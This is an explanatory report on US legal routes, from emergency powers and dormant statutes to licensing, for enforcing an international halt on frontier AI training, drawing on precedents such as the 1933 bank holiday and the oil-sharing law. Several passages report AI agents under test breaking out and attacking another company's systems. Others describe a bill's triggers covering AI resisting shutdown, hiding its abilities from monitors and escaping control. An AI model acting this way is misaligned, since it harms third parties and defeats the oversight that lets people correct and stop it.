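# National emergency powers and dormant statutes for carrying out an international AI halt

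## How an international halt becomes an order a company must obey

An international halt on frontier AI would be an agreement among states to stop training the most capable AI models, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. As of early December 2026, no states have made one. Such an agreement would bind the states that signed it but, in most countries, nobody else. Most of the organisations that train these models are private companies, and a company in California is bound by American law, regardless of what the US government has promised other governments. Each state that joins a halt therefore also needs a domestic law that lets an official issue a halt order, which is a command to a company to stop training.

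Few countries have a law for turning an international halt into an order to a company. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The US Congress has passed no general law for stopping AI, and US state laws cover reporting, assessment and disclosure. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. *The Law of Stop* is mainly about stopping systems already in use, which is probably a harder engineering problem than halting development, but the missing legal authority is much the same.

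Governments can also ask companies to stop voluntarily. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed a model release for a few weeks at the administration's request, under protest, based on voluntary agreements. A halt could last years, and a request would probably not hold that long once one company suspected that another had carried on.

### Who has asked for a halt, and who for something slower

The fullest case for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, which they think might take decades. They distinguish the halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt on demand, and argue that even people who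 doubt the need for a halt should want this capacity. Opponents of a halt power reject that argument because an official can misuse the switch once it exists.

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research increasingly done by AI systems themselves. It did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. *Pacing the Frontier* argued that competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone. It appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had broken out and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By mid-September it had 1,293 signatures,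 including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

On 12 September Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay or its direction within nine hours. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, then limits that companies in democracies would agree among themselves, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also conceded that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support. Agreements between rivals to produce less tend to raise problems under competition law.

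*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. It also outlines legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. A legal speed limit does little unless someone can order a company that exceeds it to stop. Pacing and halting may therefore need fairly similar statutes, even though they are far apart politically.

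Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal, but the White House has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump presented a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to police themselves with outside evaluators and board oversight, and that the text refers only vaguely to future laws. Officials could not use the accord to get a court order stopping a training run.

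There is even less in place between governments, and the steps China and the United States have taken fall far short of a halt. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun.

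### What officials would be stopping

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters. In training, thousands of specialised chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months, and developers then train the model further on tasks and feedback. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at least as capable as the best existing models.

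Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until its training run ends, so most proposals define the frontier by compute, the amount of calculation used in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explains the two usual measures. FLOP counts the total arithmetic operations in a run, and regulatory proposals often mention 10^25 as a first ceiling. FLOPS measures the hardware's speed in operations per second, and 10^20 is a common figure for a cluster that deserves attention. At full capacity, a cluster of that speed would reach 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, but real clusters run below capacity and would take longer.

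An order that sets a compute threshold is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but it steadily becomes less effective because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want regulators to be able to revise the threshold quickly. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below what companies now use would not pause progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

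An official who wants to stop a run has a choice of whom to address:

- The developer designed the run, knows what it is for, and can end it cleanly.
- The cloud operator rents out the chips. It can cut off a customer, but it may see only that many chips are busy and have little idea what they are computing.
- The data-centre owner controls the building and the power. Switching off the power works, and also stops the work of every other tenant.

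Sometimes one company fills all these roles, as Google does when it trains on its own chips in its own buildings. When the roles are split, an order to the developer alone depends on the developer's good faith, and an order to one cloud operator still lets the developer move a saved run to another. Perez makes a similar point about AI agents, whose activity may continue elsewhere after it is stopped in one place, and recommends emergency authority over the infrastructure. For training runs, the order should probably go to both the developer and whoever supplies its chips.

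### One halt, from the vote to the courtroom

Suppose the United States, China and a dozen other countries have agreed to ban training runs above 10^27 operations once two thirds of them vote for a halt. The vote passes in March, when a company in Texas is six weeks into a run that will exceed the limit.

The vote is the activation, the international act that brings the halt into force. Once the run passes the limit, the United States is violating its commitment for as long as it lets the run continue, but the company is not violating any obligation.

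Lawyers at the White House now have to name a domestic legal basis. They might find an emergency power, which existing law lets the president use after declaring an emergency. Congress might have passed a dormant statute years earlier, whose operative rules take effect only when a stated condition is met, in this case the vote. Or the company might need a licence to train, which a regulator can suspend. If the lawyers find none of these, the president has to ask Congress for a new law, and the training run may well finish before Congress passes it.

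Such a delay would damage the agreement. Finke assumes that states will have no technical means of shutting down one another's training, so they will comply mainly to protect their reputations. To other states, a government that wants to honour the halt but lacks the power to do so looks much like one that is cheating. Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months. A legislature could deliberate for roughly that long before rivals began to respond.

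Once there is a statute, an official has to make a finding under it. The president declares that an emergency exists, or a cabinet secretary certifies that the vote took place and meets the statutory condition (the trigger). This step gives a domestic official a real choice, even though it can look like paperwork. The official can decline to sign if they distrust the vote, or sign too readily if they want a halt for other reasons.

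The halt order must then name its recipients, define the computation they must stop, set a deadline, forbid a restart at another site, and state how long the halt lasts and the penalty for disobeying. Obeying is technically simple because engineers only have to save a copy of the current parameters, known as a checkpoint, and end the job. The company can later resume from the same place. Checking that the company has obeyed takes more work. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that enforcement without verification invites covert evasion, and they propose that inspectors audit chip supply chains and review computing logs.

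The company can ask a federal judge the same afternoon to suspend the order while the case proceeds. The judge will consider whether the statute gives the official this power, whether the evidence supports the finding, and whether the order violates the Constitution. If the judge suspends the order, the run resumes, and the court's decision puts the United States in breach again.

### Why the president cannot simply enforce the agreement

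American courts often cannot enforce a ratified treaty, even though the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. The Supreme Court explained why in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican national, to death without telling him of his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Nobody disputed that the country had an international obligation, but the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. In the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the justices read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches.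 Lawyers call such a treaty non-self-executing, meaning that American courts will not enforce it until Congress passes a law to carry it out.

An AI agreement would probably also not bind American companies directly. States usually promise to "take the measures necessary" to achieve something, which is again a promise of later action. A vote to activate a halt would resemble the international court's ruling, because a body outside the United States would make it after ratification. Negotiators could try for wording that binds companies directly, with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, but most American lawyers think that a treaty cannot create a crime by itself, so criminal penalties would still need a statute. In Britain and Canada, no treaty changes domestic law until Parliament legislates. The Dutch constitution gives direct effect to some treaty provisions and even to some decisions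 of international bodies.

What about the president's own authority? The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power five years earlier and had decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, about eight weeks after the seizure. Judges still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in his concurring opinion:

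1. A president who acts with the authorisation of Congress, express or implied, has the most power he can have.
2. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. Where he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

A president who halted AI training without a statute would be, at best, in Jackson's "zone of twilight", the middle of his three categories of presidential power. Relying on a non-self-executing treaty would leave the president in a weaker position, because *Medellín* put a president who tries to enforce such a treaty alone in Jackson's lowest category. A halt order therefore needs a statute, and two other doctrines affect what kind.

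Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim vast economic or political power. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over legislative power without a principle to guide its use. A statute that let an official stop AI training at will would invite a challenge on that ground, though courts have rarely accepted such challenges.

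### Four positions

People who have thought about where a halt order should come from give roughly four answers.

- Use the emergency powers already in force. In the United States these are chiefly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which presidents block foreign transactions, and the Defense Production Act, under which they direct industrial production. They are available today and need no vote.
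- Pass a dormant statute now, while there is time to debate it, and let it wait for an international activation.
- License frontier training in ordinary times, so that a regulator who already knows the companies can suspend their licences when a halt begins.
- Give governments no such power, because they would use it badly, or for something else, or at the wrong time.

Much of the disagreement between the first two camps is about how far old statutes reach. The emergency economic powers cover only property and transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so they are hard to apply to an American company training a model in Texas. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get things made, and it is unclear how far an official could use it to stop something. The major questions doctrine is mostly a problem for those relying on old statutes, while nondelegation is mostly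 a problem for anyone drafting a new law. Supporters of a dormant statute have to show that Congress may make a law's effect depend on a decision taken abroad, and that drafters can write a trigger that officials can neither ignore nor abuse. Licensing avoids some of these problems, but it means regulating companies every day to prepare for a halt that may never happen.

Opponents of any halt power doubt that careful drafting would keep it limited. They can also point to the lawsuits and compensation claims that would follow an order. They ask whether the other parties to the agreement, especially China, could and would stop their own companies. Amodei shares this last worry. He argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

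## The case for relying on emergency powers already in force

If states voted for a halt next month, officials would have to carry it out with existing laws, which is why some people favour emergency powers. A president can declare an emergency in an afternoon, without waiting for Congress to pass a bill.

Supporters also see an advantage in how loosely Congress wrote the old statutes. Anyone drafting a law specifically for an AI halt has to guess who will be training, on what hardware and above what threshold. Emergency laws mostly describe what a president may do without specifying the circumstances, so they can cover events that nobody foresaw. In 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with a lending power enacted in 1932, as the law professors Posner and Vermeule recount in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009). They add that American courts tend not to intervene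 at the start of an emergency and to reassert themselves once the fear has faded.

### Two surveys from 2024

The fullest list of candidate laws is in the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo on whether the US government could track and license AI chips, frontier training and the release of models without a new statute. The memo covers eleven groups of laws, in descending order of likely usefulness. These are the top five:

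| Authority | What officials might do with it | Likelihood of use, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand reports on training; steer chips or work away from unsafe developers | In use for reports; more use reasonably likely |
| Export controls | Require licences to send chips, software or model weights abroad | In use for chips; new uses likely soon |
| Emergency powers | Restrict foreign transactions; close or seize electronic devices under the Communications Act of 1934 | In use for checks on foreign cloud customers; closing devices unlikely |
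| Federal funding conditions | Write safety rules into government contracts and grants | Reasonably likely |
| Consumer protection law | Sue developers over unfair or deceptive practices | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking |

Foreign-investment review, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright, antitrust, and the laws on biological and chemical weapons are rated lower. The ratings estimate whether officials would use a law. The Institute for Law & AI declined to guess whether officials would win in court, because that would depend on the details. Its short answer to whether existing law would be enough was "no", and a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

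That concession is about licensing, which needs standing rules and a staff to apply them. A halt needs only one prohibition, so an old statute might authorize one even if it could not support a licensing system. But a company has far more reason to sue over a ban than over a reporting requirement.

The memo also describes how the president can use section 708 of the Defense Production Act to approve voluntary agreements between companies, which gives companies acting under them a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute for Law & AI mentions agreements to pause, or to set a common pace for the growth of training runs. This would help with the legal difficulty Amodei raised about coordination between rivals, but it would not give officials a way to stop a company from leaving an agreement.

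*The White House*, a 2024 chapter by the Washington think tank Center for American Progress and the group Governing for Impact, is more hopeful about emergency statutes. It mainly recommends planning, modelled on the National Response Plan that the government drew up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Security Council would write a memorandum describing how AI could endanger the country, set criteria for emergency action, and match each scenario to a legal power. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would publish an opinion on whether the planned responses were lawful.

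The chapter also suggests how the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could be used against an American developer. The Act requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, and a model trained on foreign-made chips might qualify. The Center for American Progress cites the president's inherent constitutional power to protect the country from immediate danger as a fallback. It presents all these options to provoke discussion and says each needs further vetting.

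Neither organisation was writing about an international halt. The Center for American Progress was considering an AI system that suddenly becomes dangerous, such as trading software that crashes the stock market. Its planning memorandum would still be useful for a halt, since officials could prepare the declaration and the orders before any vote, but a president who disliked the plan could discard it.

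Several things have changed since 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for both the reporting rule and the cloud-customer checks in the table. The Defense Production Act, as the Institute for Law & AI described it, was due to expire in September 2025, so its powers now depend on what Congress has renewed. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 supports the prediction about export controls.

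The largest change came from the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision on President Trump's tariffs, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts's opinion held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). A ban on AI training is different from a tariff, and the Act's text does let presidents prohibit some transactions. Still, there is less reason than in 2024 to expect judges to read the statute generously.

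### Act first, ratify later

The legal argument draws on a broader theory about how governments behave in a crisis. Posner and Vermeule compared the American responses to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases the executive moved at once, and Congress then gave it large new powers. After the attacks, the administration shut down air travel, and Congress authorised military force a week later. The Supreme Court first ruled on the merits of the president's counterterrorism powers in 2004. When it ruled against the administration in 2006 and 2008, it ordered more legal process but not anyone's release.

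Their explanation is that legislators and judges have little choice, because the public wants action, the threat is hard to understand, and the agencies know more about it than anyone else. Borrowing from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, they argue that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they extended the argument to ordinary government and claimed that elections and public opinion restrain presidents much more than law does. If they are right, a popular and trusted president's halt order would probably survive even if its legal authority were doubtful.

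The main scholarly reply, Huq's *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012), begins by recounting how Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, in September 2008 and begged for legislation. Paulson and the Federal Reserve's chairman had just told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. Paulson would have had no reason to beg if law did not constrain the executive.

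Huq gives other examples. Congress blocked President Obama's plan to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay when it denied him the money. In 2011 Obama declined to raise the federal debt ceiling on his own authority, although Posner and Vermeule publicly urged him to. Huq accepts that presidents sometimes get around the law. He argues that legal rules and political pressure restrain presidents together, and that neither restrains them much by itself.

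Huq's account seems the better guide to an AI halt, mainly because a halt might last for years. A president can prevail in the first few weeks by acting quickly, but an order that runs for years also needs money from Congress and favourable rulings from judges, and its opponents will have time to organise. Congress never ratified the tariffs, for example, and the Supreme Court struck them down, but only after they had been in force for about a year. A halt order would achieve a good deal in that time, provided no judge suspended it.

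### How Roosevelt closed the banks

The best precedent for stopping a whole domestic industry this way is from March 1933. Depositors had been withdrawing cash and gold from American banks for weeks. On 2 March President Hoover, with two days left in office, asked the Federal Reserve Board about closing every bank under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The Act let the president regulate foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold and currency. But the country was at peace, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) points out that the Act seemed intended only for wartime.

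Hoover's attorney general told him that the authority was weak, "a mere shoe string", according to Francis Awalt's *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969). Awalt took part in most of the meetings as acting Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of national banks. The attorney general advised Hoover to act only if everyone consented and emergency legislation would follow. Hoover therefore wanted President-elect Roosevelt to agree to closing the banks and promise to summon Congress. Roosevelt thought Hoover already had enough authority and refused to commit himself before taking office. Officials spent the night before the inauguration asking governors to close the banks in their states.

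Roosevelt took office on 4 March. The next day he summoned Congress to meet on 9 March, and at one in the morning on 6 March he signed a proclamation closing the banks. *Bank Holiday, March 6-9, 1933, Inclusive* (1933) suspended all banking transactions in the country, at institutions ranging from the Federal Reserve banks to credit unions. Banks could not pay out deposits or make loans. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000 or, for individuals, up to ten years in prison. The Treasury secretary could allow exceptions. The proclamation cited a power over gold, currency and foreign exchange, so its ban on ordinary lending stretched the statute a second time.

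Congress convened on 9 March and passed the Emergency Banking Act that evening. Many members had no chance to read it before the vote, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The Act approved everything the president had done under the 1917 law since 4 March and extended that law to any national emergency he declared. Roosevelt prolonged the closure the same day, and banks began to reopen on 13 March.

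Much of this speed came from preparation. Roosevelt's proclamation was a light revision of one that Hoover's officials had already drafted. The Act's title on reorganising failed banks came from a draft that Awalt had kept locked in his office for months.

The episode shows that a president can stop an American industry overnight on weak legal authority, but also that much depends on Congress, which approved the closure within days. When President Truman seized the steel mills, he reported it to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing, and he lost in court. Another difference is that the steel companies sued immediately, whereas the banks had good reasons to welcome the closure.

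### Where the comparison breaks down

According to Silber's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009), every state had already closed its banks or limited withdrawals by 4 March 1933. Roosevelt's order replaced these differing state restrictions with one national policy. An AI halt, by contrast, would interrupt companies working at full speed.

The closure also helped the banks, because it ended the run on their deposits. Silber argues that the new Act, together with the Federal Reserve's commitment to supply unlimited currency, in effect fully guaranteed deposits in the banks that reopened. By the end of March the public had returned two thirds of the cash it had hoarded. But a halt could offer an AI company, at most, some assurance that its rivals have stopped too. That assurance may have some value to companies whose leaders blame competition for how fast they move.

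Roosevelt's order also closed the banks for only about a week, which left little time for a lawsuit. A company facing a halt of several years would have a strong reason to sue.

In 1933 the emergency was obvious. Posner and Vermeule found that both crises they studied began with an event everyone could see, and that this event made the experts' warnings believable. States might vote for an AI halt to prevent such an event, and the president would then be declaring an emergency based on a forecast. Even a visible incident may not be enough. After the attack on Hugging Face, the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

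The law that Roosevelt used is no longer available either. In the 1970s a Senate committee counted 470 statutes that gave presidents standby emergency powers, and Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president must now declare each emergency publicly, name the powers he intends to use, report to Congress, and renew the declaration every year. According to the Congressional Research Service, in 1977 Congress limited the relevant part of the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and passed IEEPA for other emergencies. IEEPA is aimed at threats from abroad, so a president who wanted to shut a purely domestic industry today would have a harder time finding a statute than Roosevelt did.

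### What would have to be true

For emergency powers to carry a halt in the United States, at least one existing statute has to cover the training itself. There are three main candidates:

- Does IEEPA apply to an American company training a model at home, perhaps because its chips or investors are foreign?
- Can officials use the Defense Production Act to stop work?
- Can export controls stop a training run, or only limit who gets access to the model?

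A yes to one of these would still leave some hard questions about the courts and Congress:

- Will judges accept a vote by other governments, with no disaster yet, as grounds for an emergency?
- Is the general wording of an old statute clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine?
- Will judges leave the order in force while the company sues, and will Congress ratify it if they do not?

Other governments would also need emergency laws that apply to their own developers. An American order issued overnight would achieve little if the other parties to the agreement had to wait for their legislatures to act.

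## The case for passing a dormant statute in advance

A legislature can also deliberate before the international vote and pass a dormant (or contingent) statute. For an AI halt, the statute might prohibit training a model with more than 10^27 operations from the time the secretary of state certifies that the parties have voted for a halt until the halt ends. If such a law existed when the vote passed in March, the secretary could sign the certificate the next day, and the company in Texas would have to stop.

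The main advantage of passing a statute in advance is that Congress would have explicitly authorised the order, so government lawyers would not have to argue that an old sanctions or production law covers AI training. Explicit authorisation satisfies the major questions doctrine and puts the president in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. Unlike the drafters of the 1933 banking law, the drafters would have no deadline, so they could also settle who receives the order and how a company appeals.

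A dormant statute would also reassure the other parties to the agreement, who might otherwise mistake a government's lack of legal power for cheating. They could read the statute before signing, and even make such a law a condition of joining.

Supporters add that the law imposes no burden until the trigger is met. This is roughly true for companies, which could train as before, but less true for the government, which would need staff who know which companies are training above the threshold and where.

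### What Perez counted

AI legislation so far does little to meet this need. Perez reached his figure of seven instruments in forty by reviewing laws and international texts whose main purpose is to govern AI, along with technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He left out older laws that now also apply to AI, such as vehicle codes. He counted a provision if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required developers to build in the capacity to halt. Provisions that only covered cutting off a single user did not count. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

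The ratio makes the gap look slightly larger than it is, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and several others are voluntary. But even the seven would be little help in an international halt, because they deal with systems in use, services, or products on the market. Only voluntary documents address development. OpenAI, for example, commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

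The survey also excludes general trade and emergency laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, so it cannot show that officials lack any power.

### Two laws that wait on an international decision

Congress has passed laws of this kind before. Section 5 of the *United Nations Participation Act* of 1945 applies "whenever the United States is called upon by the Security Council" to impose sanctions short of armed force. The president may then restrict or prohibit economic relations and communications between the target country and anyone under American jurisdiction, and wilful violation of those restrictions is a crime.

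Malloy writes in *United Nations Participation Act (1945)* that Congress wanted a way to keep the commitments the country had made in the UN Charter. Presidents seldom used section 5 of the act until 1990, but then used it against Iraq, Libya, Yugoslavia and Haiti, among others, so the power still worked after decades of near-idleness. In 1994 President Clinton delegated it in advance through an order, available on govinfo, that lets officials use section 5 for any other arms embargo the Security Council might require.

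Congress could still override Section 5, however. In 1971 it allowed imports of chrome, a strategically important metal, from Southern Rhodesia, whose government the UN considered illegal. The Security Council had imposed an embargo on the country, and the United States remained in breach of it until 1977. Section 5 also would not suit an AI halt, because it covers dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, and a company training a model in Texas may have no relevant foreign dealings.

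A closer model comes from the oil shortages of the 1970s. In November 1974, the United States and other oil-importing countries agreed on the International Energy Program. According to GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, members would share oil if supplies fell by 7 percent or more. Private companies held most of the American oil, so the government needed a law to make them deliver it. Congress included one in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, *Public Law 94-163* (1975), under the heading "Standby Energy Authorities".

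Section 251 of the Act lets the president require companies that produce, refine, transport or store petroleum to do what is necessary to meet the country's sharing obligations. Under the current text in the U.S. Code, a rule can take effect only when:

- an international energy supply emergency exists and the programme's oil-sharing system has been activated;
- the president has found that the United States needs the rule to fulfil its obligations;
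- the president has sent the rule and the finding to Congress.

The rule lapses at most 12 months after the president sends it. Drafters of an AI statute could copy much of section 251, because it already separates the international activation from the domestic certification and limits how long the resulting rule lasts.

The Energy Department also wrote the regulation ahead of time. *Standby Mandatory International Oil Allocation* (1979) explains how officials would issue a supply order to a company and gives the company five days to ask for a review. The regulation returns to standby within 60 days after the sharing system is switched off. Government lawyers prepared too, with a memorandum (U.S. Department of Justice, 1982) that reviewed the standby energy powers and the different threshold for using each.

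Nobody knows how well all this would work, because members have apparently never activated the sharing system. Even the largest emergency release ever, the 400 million barrels of oil members agreed to release in March 2026, came from reserves, as Biller reports in *IEA*. In 1981, GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* questioned whether the system was workable, because its data contained errors and it had no full procedure for settling price disputes.

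### The abortion bans of 2022

Abortion law, a very different field, offers better evidence of what happens when a trigger is met. On 24 June 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected a right to abortion. Thirteen states had already passed bans that would take effect if this happened. According to The 19th (2022), a nonprofit news site, the bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota took effect as soon as the court published its opinion, and Missouri's attorney general certified that state's ban in under ten minutes. South Dakota's ban had been dormant since 2005. The 19th reported that by 5 July officials had issued the required certification in every state that needed one except Wyoming.

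Judges then blocked the bans in Louisiana and Utah within three days, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported. Abortion-rights activists had argued that Louisiana's law was unclear. In late July, the bans in Utah and Kentucky were still on hold, according to the Washington Examiner.

Much of the remaining delay came from one ambiguous word, "judgment". Idaho, Tennessee and Texas had tied their bans to the Supreme Court's judgment, a formal document that the court issues some weeks after its opinion, so their bans took effect on 25 August, two months after the ruling. North Dakota's attorney general certified the judgment on 28 June, before the Supreme Court had issued it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a state court found this premature, so he had to certify again a month later. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that another ruling put the ban on hold the day before the new effective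 date.

Dormant laws can take effect very quickly, but judges can stop them almost as quickly. An AI halt would probably go less smoothly. The officials who certified the abortion bans mostly wanted them, and the trigger was a ruling that anyone could read on the Supreme Court's website. A secretary of state might be much less keen on a halt, and could more easily dispute whether a vote among foreign governments was valid. The lawsuits against the bans mostly concerned abortion itself and the wording of the laws, so they did little to settle whether a legislature may use a foreign vote as a trigger.

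### The AI Kill Switch Act and SB 1047

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is the bill in Congress closest to a halt power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year.

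Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to take four measures:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

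A company could ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. It could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year, and the penalty for other violations would be up to $2 million a day.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the bill does not cover the attack, while officials could reply that it was no longer a test once the agents got out.

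The bill would not do much for an international halt. All four measures concern systems that already exist, and a company that trained a huge model without selling anything would not be covered. The bill also does not mention treaties, so a vote by other governments would not count as an incident. Congress would have to add training runs to the measures and an international vote to the triggers, but it could keep the appeals procedure and the penalties.

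California came closer to covering training two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which Perez notes included stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and any derivatives the developer controlled. Operators of computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. But the bill would not have let an official order a shutdown, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

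H.R. 9917 is still in a House subcommittee. Lieu, who has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

### Building capacity without large new powers

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes a middle position between passing a halt law and doing nothing. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. It calls for reporting rules, whistleblower protections, better security at AI companies, and officials who can test models themselves. The main reason it gives is that such capacity takes years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably start too late.

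They also recommend rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, as a dormant statute does. But they deliberately left out any large expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. They concede that a real emergency might require such powers, but a government can also use them to punish a company it dislikes, and they think the Department of War appears to have done this to Anthropic in a contract dispute. They also consider a treaty banning frontier development bad policy, with no realistic chance of adoption soon.

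A dormant statute with an international trigger might partly address the concern about abuse, because a president could not activate it alone. It would still give the government strong power over a few companies. Bullock (2026) admits he cannot promise that nobody will abuse new authorities, but he expects companies to benefit too, since a capable government can regulate more precisely if the public suddenly demands action.

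### Whether a dormant law would still work when needed

A statute passed in advance can become outdated, and AI changes faster than oil does. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, a few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define and update the threshold. H.R. 9917 starts with the same $100 million figure but requires the homeland security secretary to revise the definitions every year.

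Officials have kept the oil regulation's fines up to date, most recently in December 2024, but the regulation still allows them to serve an order by telex, according to eCFR. An AI statute would need more regular maintenance, and probably rehearsals in which officials send practice orders to companies.

Congress can also repeal a dormant law or let it expire. The 1975 Act's powers to ration energy at home expired in 1985, and Congress repealed them in 2000. The Act's international oil-sharing power survived. When it was close to expiring in 1988, GAO told Congress that the country needed it to participate effectively in the International Energy Agency. The treaty commitment seems to have given legislators a reason to keep the law, although such commitments do not always prevail, as with Rhodesian chrome. Repeal would at least be public, so other governments would have some warning.

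The greater difficulty may be passing the law at all. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. In both precedents, Congress also acted after an agreement had been reached. It passed the UN law after the Senate had approved the Charter, and the oil law thirteen months after the energy agreement. Legislators who passed an AI law in advance would have to write a trigger for a treaty that nobody had negotiated.

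## The case for licensing frontier training and suspending licences

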